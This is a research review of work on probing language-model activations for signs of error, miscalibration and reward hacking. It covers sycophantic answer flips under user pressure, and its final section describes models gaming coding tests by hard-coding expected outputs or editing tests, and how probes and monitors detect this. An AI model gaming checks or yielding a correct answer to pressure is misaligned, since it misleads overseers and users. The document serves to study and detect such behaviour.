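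The two classifiers in Yuan and colleagues' comparison also had different inputs. The text classifier received only the first step, while the other received a hidden state from the end of that step, which depends on the problem too. Some of the gap could therefore come from information about the problem's difficulty that there was no reason to include in the step's text. The advantage of hidden states may be small once the baseline includes the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved the accuracy of correctness predictions by at most about three percentage points over the best baseline built from prompt features.

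The first-step result is also imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.787 runs from 0.634 to 0.840, and the paper gives no interval for the text classifier, so the true gap could be much smaller than 0.197. The claim that the first step achieves 98% of the full chain's performance is based on comparing 0.787 with the full-chain score of 0.800 on the same 89 chains, which is well below the headline 0.95.

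Yuan and colleagues argue from the probe's score at the first step that the model "knows" from the start whether its reasoning will succeed. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the probe's scores for right and wrong chains was largest at the first step, at 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the chain. We would expect the 7B pattern if the probe detected mistakes as the model made them. The 3B pattern is explained at least as well by the probe detecting how difficult the problem is, since the model has the problem at the first step but hasn't yet made most of its mistakes.

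### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the answers of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in four ways. The first was activation steering, which means changing the hidden state while the model writes:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one. Setting α = 1 removes the state's component along ŵ, while α = 8 reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. Steering had little effect on accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, and fell to 47% at α = 8. The larger model's rose from 60% to at most 64%.

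In the second method, which does not alter the hidden states, the model writes several chains for each problem and the probe picks the one with the lowest error score. With 12 chains per problem, at least one was right for 88% of the problems with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. The probe's choices were right for 62% of the problems with the smaller model, compared with 56% for random choices, and for 70% with the larger model, compared with 72%. A majority vote was right for 75% with either model. Choosing among attempts at the same problem is another within-problem comparison, and the probe did poorly on it. An AUROC of 0.95 within problems would have led to much better choices. This is evidence that the probe mostly detects differences between problems, but it does not show whether the model uses the signal.

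To test self-correction, the researchers asked the models to review their solutions and fix any errors. Asking for this on every answer lowered accuracy by three points, while asking only on wrong answers raised it by one point. Even a probe that identified every wrong answer could not have selected better, so the models' ability to fix their errors limited the gain.

The researchers regard the last method, activation patching, as the strongest test. They took problems that a model had solved in some attempts and not in others, and inserted hidden states from a right chain into a new attempt. They either replaced the state entirely or blended the two:

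h′ = (1 − α)h + αh(right chain)

| Edit | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Full replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, α = 0.3 | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues take the collapse under blending as evidence that the error signal is not causal. But inserting a whole hidden state from another chain can also overwrite other information, such as which numbers the model is working with and what it is about to write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this kind of mismatch between an inserted state and its new context among the reasons a patch can fail even when the model uses the information, along with redundant circuits and information spread across several places. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations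 from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions produce hidden states outside a model's natural range. This could explain why the half-and-half blend did more damage than full replacement. The model had produced the replacement state in another chain, but it may never produce the midpoint between two states.

A narrower edit can avoid much of this damage. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) patched only the component along a probe's direction in models answering multiple-choice questions. In one case with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this worked much better than replacing the full vector. Subtracting the error direction is similarly narrow, and it did little harm in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. It raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which the paper doesn't discuss, but the percentages fit a sample of about 15 problems, so the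 gain may be only two problems.

All four experiments measured accuracy, but a signal can affect how a model describes its answer without improving the answer. Removing a signal that the model has probably made a mistake won't correct the arithmetic, but it might make the model more confident. To test this, a researcher would have to change the signal and then ask the model about its answer.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the representations of an answer's tokens with averages, then asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in the answer. The tests mainly used factual questions. The model's confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break just after the answer partly reversed the fall. Restoring the state at the next token did nothing, even though a probe could decode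 correctness there too, so a failure to restore confidence from one place is weak evidence about the rest of the model. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, disrupting the state at the line break had no clear effect, apparently because the chain of thought held the same information at many other tokens.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to error detection in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers. A probe at the same line break distinguished the errors Gemma would flag from those it would accept, with an AUROC of about 0.9. When the researchers corrupted the answer and then restored the state at the line break, Gemma regained some of its ability to detect errors. A signal of this kind can therefore affect what a model reports. These were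 short factual answers, so the result doesn't establish that the signal Yuan and colleagues found in mathematical reasoning also affects what a model reports.

### A wrong number planted in the reasoning

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, controlled for difficulty by creating the errors themselves. They used a program to generate 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and wrote the answer to an earlier step into the model's side of the conversation. In the corrupted version of each problem, this answer was wrong, for example by being one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The model continued from there, and the researchers tested whether a linear probe could distinguish clean contexts from corrupted ones.

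Researchers tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without its thinking mode. The best probe for each had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Testing on new problems changed the scores by no more than 0.003, and probes still scored above 0.91 on types of error absent from their training. The models' words contained almost no warning. Without thinking mode, none of the models hedged in any of its 258 outputs. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave answers that clustered at the two ends of the scale. The researchers report that the error rates at the two ends were indistinguishable, but they give no figures.

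Here the error is in the text that the model receives, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising unusual numbers or units. The paper argues that the signal comes from the model's computation because a probe on the last token scores exactly 0.5 at layer 0, before any processing. But the last token's state at layer 0 contains no information about earlier tokens, so this score doesn't show whether those tokens reveal the error. When the researchers averaged the layer-0 states over the whole prompt, a probe reached about 0.91 for Qwen2.5-3B, so the tokens alone reveal most of the corrupted prompts. The probe may still detect something more in later layers, since it recognised answers that were off by one even when trained without such errors.

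The probes detected the corruption but didn't predict whether it would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues treat this as their central result, but the test was hard for the probes. They had been trained only to recognise corruption, and every example in the test was corrupted. There were also few failures to predict. A failure counted only if the model solved the clean version of a problem and got the corrupted version wrong, and most of the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. The 258 outputs covered 86 problems, with three outputs each, so these models had at most about 27 failures each.

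The result for thinking mode is even less informative about extended reasoning, because the model barely reasoned. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 90 tokens on the corrupted problems, whereas it wrote thousands on mathematics problems in Luo and colleagues' experiments. It solved only 12.8% of the clean problems and 1.2% of the corrupted ones, both worse than without thinking.

The study shows that models often continue from a wrong number without comment, even when a probe can easily detect the corruption. But the models' task was to solve the next step, so their silence isn't a false report. The researchers also added an instruction to recheck whenever the probe detected corruption. On 65 corrupted problems, this changed none of Qwen2.5-3B's answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Having the model recalculate the earlier step corrected 21 answers but made 16 correct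 answers wrong. When prompted, the model doesn't seem able to make much use of the information the probe detects.

### A right chain of thought with a wrong answer

A model's final answer can also contradict a correct conclusion in its chain of thought. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges included "Are you sure?", an appeal to majority opinion and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer. In one conversation, Qwen3-32B correctly answered a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. After "Are you sure?", it went through the options again in its chain of thought and concluded that C was right, but gave the user D as its answer.

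The main datasets were MT-Consistency, which contains general-knowledge questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic fields. A language model read each reasoning chain without seeing the question or the correct answer and recorded which option the chain supported. Li and colleagues looked at the first wrong answer after an initially right one. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's chain still supported the right option in 50.7% of these cases on MT-Consistency and 50.0% on MMLU-Pro. With thinking off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. GPT-4o checked 100 of the cases in which the chain was right and the answer wrong. Its label for the chain's conclusion matched the original in 86 cases and differed in one, and it found no clear conclusion in the other 13.

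Li and colleagues say that reasoning causes this gap between chain and answer. The percentages exaggerate the effect, because the model gave in much less often with thinking on. On MT-Consistency, they correspond to roughly these numbers of questions:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed from right to wrong | 67 | 179 |
| Chain still supported the right answer | 34 | 23 |
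| Chain was wrong or unclear | 33 | 156 |

With thinking, there were about 11 more cases in which the chain was right but the answer was wrong, and more than 120 fewer in which both were wrong or the chain was unclear. Results for the other models were mixed. GPT-OSS-20B, which writes its reasoning in a separate channel, had a right chain in 9 of 17 cases (52.9%) on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B-it, which wrote its reasoning as part of the answer, had a right chain in 2 of only 9 cases (22.2%).

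Other models shift to the user's wrong answer during their reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined R1-Distill-Llama-8B under user pressure and identified the sentences in its chains that pushed it towards that answer. In 41% of these sentences, the model constructed a plausible but false argument. Such an argument would be visible to a monitor that reads the chain, whereas the cases that Li and colleagues isolated contain a good argument followed by the wrong answer.

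Li and colleagues looked for where the right answer was lost by examining the probabilities that Qwen3-32B assigned to the options immediately after its chain of thought. In 80 cases where the chain was right but the answer was wrong, the right letter was the most likely option 84% of the time, and its average probability was 0.82. They conclude that something overrides the right answer between the chain and the final letter, and they found that these errors were most common when the user had suggested a specific wrong option. Pressure from the user seems to matter, but some of the errors could be chance. If a model samples its answer from these probabilities, it will choose another letter almost one time in five when the right one has a probability of 0.82. Even when the model answered correctly, the right letter had an average probability of 0.96, so an occasional wrong draw is possible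 over eight rounds of questioning.

When the chain of thought and the answer disagreed, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write a new answer to match the chain's conclusion, but this made more answers worse than it corrected. On MT-Consistency, it corrected 13% of the answers it replaced and made 56% worse. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19% and made 35% worse. They attribute the damage to the chains, which by then contained the user's wrong option as well as the right one.

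## How a correct internal verdict can be lost without concealment

A model can give a wrong answer even though its output scores contain enough information for the right one. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, to judge whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions was valid. Half were, and the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. Most of the gap between the model's answers and the probe's performance came from a badly placed decision threshold between YES and NO.

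### The logic test

The test used 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out for 20 topics. The model received the premises and a proposed conclusion, and had to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. Each of the 600 proofs appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false version that differed by a single edit. Most edits reversed the conclusion's meaning. A few kept the same words but rearranged them, for example by swapping the application that builds successfully with the module marked as tested.

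The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one and rotated through all 30. It classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. On 73 false conclusions worded almost the same as the true ones, its AUROC was still about 0.90. The model's answer was always the same word, so the probe couldn't have got the verdict from its wording.

However, some of the probe's success had little to do with logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a new probe still scored 0.817, because many of the false conclusions sounded implausible on their own. The premises mattered most when the edit swapped the roles of two things in the sentence: the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. So the model was checking conclusions against premises to some extent, but the headline score overstates how well.

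### A good ranking behind a constant YES

Before a model writes a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary an output score, called a logit. The logit margin is the difference between two of these scores:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = u·h

Here h is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the weight vectors that the model uses to score YES and NO. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES when the margin m is above zero. The margin is much like a linear probe, except that the model's own weights fix its direction and its threshold is always zero.

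For Qwen3-0.6B, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones. Six made-up margins show how the model could still answer YES every time.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer, threshold 0 | Answer, threshold 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.5 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 2.9 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES | NO |
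| Invalid | 2.0 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. But every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES six times and is right three times. With a threshold of 2.7, it would be right five times.

The real margins had the same problem. All 1,200 were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance Villuri and colleagues call the offset. They corrected for it by fitting a single new threshold on 29 structures and testing it on the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. Both corrections need only the output scores, not the hidden states.

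Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about the same level, 81.4%. The examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUROC of the margin hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. They seem to have improved accuracy mainly by shifting the margins, with little effect on how well the margins separated good conclusions from bad ones.

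Letting the same model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering helped more. Its accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as that of the probe on hidden states from before any reasoning. So the constant YES is a failure of one-word answers, and a model can avoid most of it by working through the problem first.

### Larger models and other prompts

The offset had disappeared in the 4-billion-parameter version of the model.

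| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's free answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 outputs contained neither YES nor NO. Its margins were fine, and using them directly avoided the problem.

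In the larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin was only about 0.01. The probe still gave the correct verdict on 63% (about 52) of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which amounts to only about 22 more correct verdicts than the model gave. The probe must therefore have been wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model had judged correctly, so it isn't necessarily right when the two disagree.

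The researchers also varied the phrasing of the question, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models from three families. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance however good the ranking was. The AUROC of the margin varied much less than accuracy, so changing the prompt mostly shifted the margins relative to the threshold.

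The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, which a new threshold can't fix. The model had apparently attached the verdict to the wrong letter.

### Telling miscalibration, concealment and absence apart

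When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the logit margin with a probe to find out why.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of logit margin | AUROC of probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealment | About 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Low | Neither |

"Concealment" here means that the hidden states contain the verdict in a direction that the model doesn't use when it scores its answer. It doesn't imply deception, and the paper's other name for it, misalignment of the readout direction, is less suggestive. A single model can have more than one of these problems. Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic test was mostly miscalibration, with a small amount of concealment reflected in the gap between 0.887 and 0.964.

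The researchers also built a test that a small model should fail, to check that their method would not find hidden knowledge everywhere. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so no position looked more plausible than any other. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500, which is chance level.

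Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. The model probably couldn't follow such a path without writing anything down.

For paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This result fits less well with the main claim by Villuri and colleagues, that the output scores already contain most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge. The claim holds for their logic test, but in this test, where plausibility doesn't help, the gap between probe and margin was larger and the margin was too weak for any threshold to improve accuracy much. The 1.7B model's result on the ant task was closer to the logic test. Its margin scored 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

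Other experiments have found larger gaps between hidden states and output scores, although the comparisons are less direct. Goel and colleagues planted wrong numbers in arithmetic problems and tried to detect them with probes and from the models' output probabilities. The probes scored at least 0.98, while none of the output measures they list, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next words, exceeded 0.70. But those measures reflect general uncertainty about what to write next. A more direct comparison would ask the model whether the earlier step was right and record the margin between yes and no.

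*Grounding Probes* (2026) tested, both by asking directly and by probing hidden states, whether four models could detect unsupported claims in text written by other models. The probes had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, but one 3-billion-parameter model almost never answered yes when asked. On texts that described structured data, its answers also ranked the texts slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.421). Changing the threshold can't fix such a ranking, so this looks more like concealment in the geometric sense. However, the comparison favors the probe, because it was trained on texts labeled as faulty or not, while the model was only asked the question.

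### What the written answer already reveals

In most experiments on correctness, the model writes its own answer, whose form may be enough to predict whether it is right. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions of their proofs instead of judging them, and two strong language models graded the results. The researchers compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, including its length, formatting and apparent completeness.

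For the 4B model, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. Under lenient grading, the scores were 0.970 and 0.837. Combining the two did not improve the result. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which is easy to see without examining the hidden states. Before the answer began, four simple measures of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises, also beat every probe.

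Poor labels can make this worse. Suppose a program marks an answer as correct when it contains four of the five key words in the reference answer. A long, rambling answer may pass, while a short, accurate paraphrase fails. A probe that detects only length will then appear to detect correctness. Testing it on new problems won't expose the mistake, because the same program labels those too. When Villuri and colleagues used keyword labels like these, probes scored 0.856 on new problems, and the ten features scored about the same, at 0.870. Careful grading reduced the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked.

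*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar problem in hallucination research, where answer length alone often worked as well as more sophisticated detectors. Wrong answers tended to be longer in that research, whereas many in the logic experiment were fragments. A probe that relies on length could therefore do well on one dataset and fail on the other.

The visible answer doesn't explain every probe result. In *Grounding Probes*, length was useless on summaries (0.515), while the probes scored between 0.770 and 0.838. In Kirin's GSM8K test, hidden states also improved on length and token confidence, but the AUROC gain of 0.066 (interval 0.021 to 0.112) was much smaller than a probe's score alone would suggest.

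### Base models and post-training

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through post-training, which trains it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. People tend to like agreement, so post-training seems a plausible cause of the constant YES. Villuri and colleagues tested this explanation on base models, which haven't had post-training.

The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had the offset, so post-training didn't create it. The base model's margin ranked conclusions well (AUROC 0.91), but it averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and the model almost always answered YES. The base 4B model had almost no offset and was 91.4% accurate. The tuned 0.6B model had a larger offset than its base version, 4.6 standard deviations, but it is unclear whether post-training caused the increase because the two versions received prompts in different formats. When the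 researchers gave the tuned 0.6B model the base model's prompt, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.60.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) found much the same in a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, which judged whether research proposals were sound. The base version recognised 19.0% of the weak proposals as weak, and the post-trained version 19.2%. A harsher prompt raised these figures to 98.7% and 89.3%, but the models then recognised only 3.4% and 17.2% of the strong proposals as strong. The wording of the prompt changed the verdicts far more than post-training did.

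Post-training does greatly change a different measure, the probability that a model gives to its own factual answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that base models made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors on 22,267 questions, and that post-training multiplied them. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264. The information needed for better-calibrated answers may survive post-training. Miao and Ungar used confidence-related directions from base models to shift the verbalised confidence of the tuned versions in all three model families they tried. Further reinforcement learning can also change a probe's verdicts without erasing the distinction behind them. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Bottman and Oblomkov found that a frozen probe's scores shifted past its threshold but still separated the two classes.

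### Whether models use their error signals

Whether a verdict reaches the answer is a separate question from whether a model uses a signal that its finished answer is wrong. The best evidence on the second question comes from experiments in which Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma check its own answers to trivia questions.

Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. This resembles a constant YES, and a different threshold would change it. If the scores behind the verdicts are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold midway between the two averages would make Gemma accept about 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. But a bias towards accepting answers can be reasonable when most of them are right. Here 75.5% were right, and moving the threshold to the midpoint would lower the share of correct verdicts from about 82% to 80%.

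The researchers then asked Gemma for what it now believed was the correct answer, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of those changes produced a right one. A classifier using Gemma's verbalised confidence, the probability of its first answer and the strength of its verdict could not predict which changes would succeed, scoring 0.475. A probe at the line break after the first answer scored 0.614. The same kind of probe scored 0.679 for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.862 when Gemma judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

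The probe's score of 0.614 is modest, and the controls don't rule out simpler explanations. A probe on an early token of the question had no such success, which is reassuring. But a classifier using only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was correct. The researchers call this near chance and don't specify whether it covers the same 856 cases. If it does, the probe did only slightly better than the classifier.

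They also checked whether the probe was only detecting how well Gemma knew the answer. They sampled 20 answers to each question and added the share that were right to the baseline. The line-break probe still raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934. The baseline can't have reached 0.915 on the 856 changed answers alone, since the outputs had predicted nothing there. The test probably also included the many right answers that Gemma left unchanged, which are easy to predict. Among the changed answers, the probe may therefore still be detecting which questions Gemma knows well enough to get right on a second attempt.

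The same explanation could apply to a version of the test in which GPT-4o supplied wrong answers for Gemma to check. Probes predicted Gemma's successful corrections with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly by itself, so predicting whether it would correct GPT-4o's mistake is close to predicting whether it could answer the question correctly.

The line-break probe did much better at predicting whether Gemma would accept an answer, with an AUROC of 0.986. This is less surprising given that, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out, a model must encode its own decisions but need not encode whether its output is factually correct.

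The causal tests are more persuasive. Kumaran and colleagues measured error detection with d′, which is zero when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Corrupting the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the state at the line break in one middle layer raised it to 0.89. A probe could also decode Gemma's verdict at two later positions, but restoring the states there had no effect. Removing the trial-specific information from the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer held the same information. Removing it from both positions impaired error detection more in some layers than removing it from the answer token alone.

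Yuan and colleagues concluded from their failed interventions, among other things, that error signals are read-outs with no causal role. These results conflict with that claim, but the intervention behind them restored the whole state, which contains more than the direction a probe finds. The results also bear only on whether such a signal can affect a model's judgement of its answer, since nobody tested whether changing it would improve Gemma's second answer.

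Models also seem to use confidence when they decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to decline. The earlier confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would decline than the difficulty of the question was. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

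The researchers added a direction to Gemma's hidden states that was meant to raise or lower its confidence. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers built the direction by comparing cases where Gemma strongly preferred answering over declining with cases where it only slightly preferred answering. The push may therefore have acted partly on the preference for answering, not only on an estimate of being right.

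In this experiment, Gemma's decisions to decline were based on a rough confidence estimate, and the probes found no more accurate verdict in its hidden states. A probe just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for confidence calculated from the output scores. After the researchers accounted for that confidence and the model's verbalised confidence, any remaining information about correctness in the hidden states predicted declining at chance level (0.51).

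## Detecting reward hacking from activations

Researchers can label the training examples for a correctness probe with an answer key, but no such key exists for reward hacking, because the grader accepts a successful hack. Researchers have to decide what counts as a hack and label their examples some other way, and the probe learns whatever distinguishes the examples labeled as hacks from the others. Otherwise, the method is the same as for a correctness probe.

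### Three ways to label the same code

The function that was supposed to add up the primes below n passed its two tests by returning 17 for n = 10 and 77 for n = 20. If a model tried the same trick but wrote 76 instead of 77, the function would fail a test even though the model had cheated in the same way. Researchers who have trained one copy of a model to hack and left another copy honest could label code by which copy wrote it, by whether it attempts a shortcut, or by whether the shortcut succeeds.

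| Code | Label by copy | Label by attempt | Label by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-trained copy returns 17 and 77 | Hack | Hack | Hack |
| Hack-trained copy returns 17 and 76 | Hack | Hack | Honest |
| Hack-trained copy adds up the primes | Hack | Honest | Honest |
| Honest copy returns 17 and 77 | Honest | Hack | Hack |

A probe could score well on any of these labels and still be bad at predicting the other two.

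### Labels from the model variant

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two variants of each of several models from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one variant on ordinary instructions and answers, and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit weaknesses in how they will be scored. They then converted the hidden states into sparse features, most of which are zero for any given token, labelled each token by the variant that had produced it, and trained linear classifiers to predict that label. They averaged the results over tokens and the last four layers, and counted an answer as a hack if the average was at least 0.5.

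Both variants answered the same prompts, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the question. But the two training datasets could have taught the variants different writing styles, and the classifier might have recognised those.

Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the classifier on unseen model variants trained on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacks. Its average score generally rose with the share of hacks, though less clearly for Qwen. They interpret this as a sign that the method generalises, but we would expect the same rise from a classifier that measured how much a variant resembled the hack-trained one.

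A better test is whether the classifier can identify the hacks among a single variant's answers. The researchers compared its labels with GPT-4o's and calculated F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that were right with the share of hacks caught. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixed variants, but they are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many answers GPT-4o labeled as hacks. If 80% were hacks, a classifier that flagged every answer would score 0.89. The classifier scored only 0.78 on the fully hack-trained Qwen variant, perhaps because it flagged the variant's honest answers too.

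Wilhelm and colleagues also prompted the models to write 64 to 512 tokens of reasoning before answering. Llama's hack score was highest early in the reasoning, while Qwen's rose towards the end. They argue that such signals can reveal a hack before the answer appears. They may be right, but a classifier that detects the variant could also give a high score from the start. The models were instruction-tuned and only prompted to reason, so the results may not carry over to models trained to reason at length.

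### Attempted and successful shortcuts

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, labelled each piece of work separately. They collected 173,561 trajectories from Qwen3-8B, each with up to three rounds of writing code, running tests and revising. The model could edit the tests in one setting but only read them in the other, where any cheating had to be in its solution, for example by printing the expected outputs.

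GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, and 12 hidden test cases per problem tested whether the solution worked. A trajectory counted as an attempt if it contained a shortcut, and as a success if the shortcut also passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. If the model had left editable tests alone and failed them, the researchers automatically labelled the work honest without using GPT-5.4. A human annotator, assisted by a language model, agreed with the attempt labels on 97.0% of 305 trajectories.

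The main measure was AUROC, computed within each problem and averaged over the 239 of 315 test problems that had both shortcuts and honest work. None of the test problems appeared in training.

When the tests were editable, probes trained on successful hacks detected other successful hacks well, with AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.987, but their AUROCs on attempted hacks were only 0.133 to 0.650. An AUROC of 0.133 means the probe usually scored the honest trajectory higher than the attempted hack. Probes trained on attempted hacks detected such attempts with AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.998.

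The training labels explain most of this. Only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the editable-test training data counted as successes, so a probe trained on successes learned to treat the other 97% as honest. Nearly all the successes in the full training data came from the read-only setting, so a shortage of successful test-editing examples could also explain the result. To check this, Jiang and colleagues trained probes on editable-test data alone, with the same number of positive examples for each label. The probe trained on attempts scored 0.941 and the one trained on successes scored 0.435. The success-trained probe could still distinguish successful shortcuts from honest solutions that passed (0.851), but not failed shortcuts from honest failures (0.471).

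The choice of label mattered less when the tests were read-only and almost four fifths of shortcuts succeeded. One probe trained on successes separated failed shortcuts from honest failures with an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.997 when trained on attempts. For other probes, the difference was as large as 0.15. Training on successes can therefore work, but it is risky when most shortcuts fail.

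A probe trained on one kind of shortcut may also miss another. A last-token probe trained only on the editable-test data scored 0.592 on the read-only problems, while a probe trained on the same data that averaged its eight highest token scores reached 0.959. Some of the signal carried over, but how much a probe could use depended on how it combined the tokens.

The model in these experiments doesn't seem to have written a chain of thought. The prompts asked for complete code files, with a limit of 600 tokens per round, and the paper never mentions reasoning text. The results therefore can't show that hidden states reveal a hack that written reasoning leaves out.

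The model also had little reason to conceal its shortcuts. The prompts told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version added that recognising the example inputs and printing their outputs would count as success. When the researchers removed this permission from the read-only prompt, the share of trajectories with shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%. Removing "by any means necessary" from the editable-test prompt changed the share only slightly, from 16.3% to 19.5%. The probes still worked well without that phrase, so they weren't just detecting the model's response to it. But in the main read-only test set, the model openly named the shortcut in a code comment in 93% of its cheating solutions.

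### What hidden states add to the visible code

If the code itself reveals a shortcut, a probe may add little. Jiang and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that used 22 simple features of the final files, such as how many test cases were missing and how many expected outputs appeared in the solution.

They also tested a "self-report probe". They ran the model again on the final files, followed by the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and trained a probe on the hidden state at the end. The researchers supplied the answer, so this isn't a self-report by the model. The model also processes the finished code again, so the probe may detect the shortcut in the code rather than the model's awareness of having taken it. A simpler alternative was to ask Qwen3-8B whether the submission took a shortcut and use the logit margin between yes and no.

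| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Asking Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Self-report probe | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Probe on hidden states while writing | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Hidden states plus file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The file features did almost as well as the probes overall and slightly better than the probe on hidden states when the model could edit the tests. The researchers estimate that errors in their rule-based labels could account for differences of 0.002 to 0.006, so the order of the best detectors is uncertain. The gaps were larger at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, where the combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts, the probe on hidden states 92%, the self-report probe 91% and the file features 75%.

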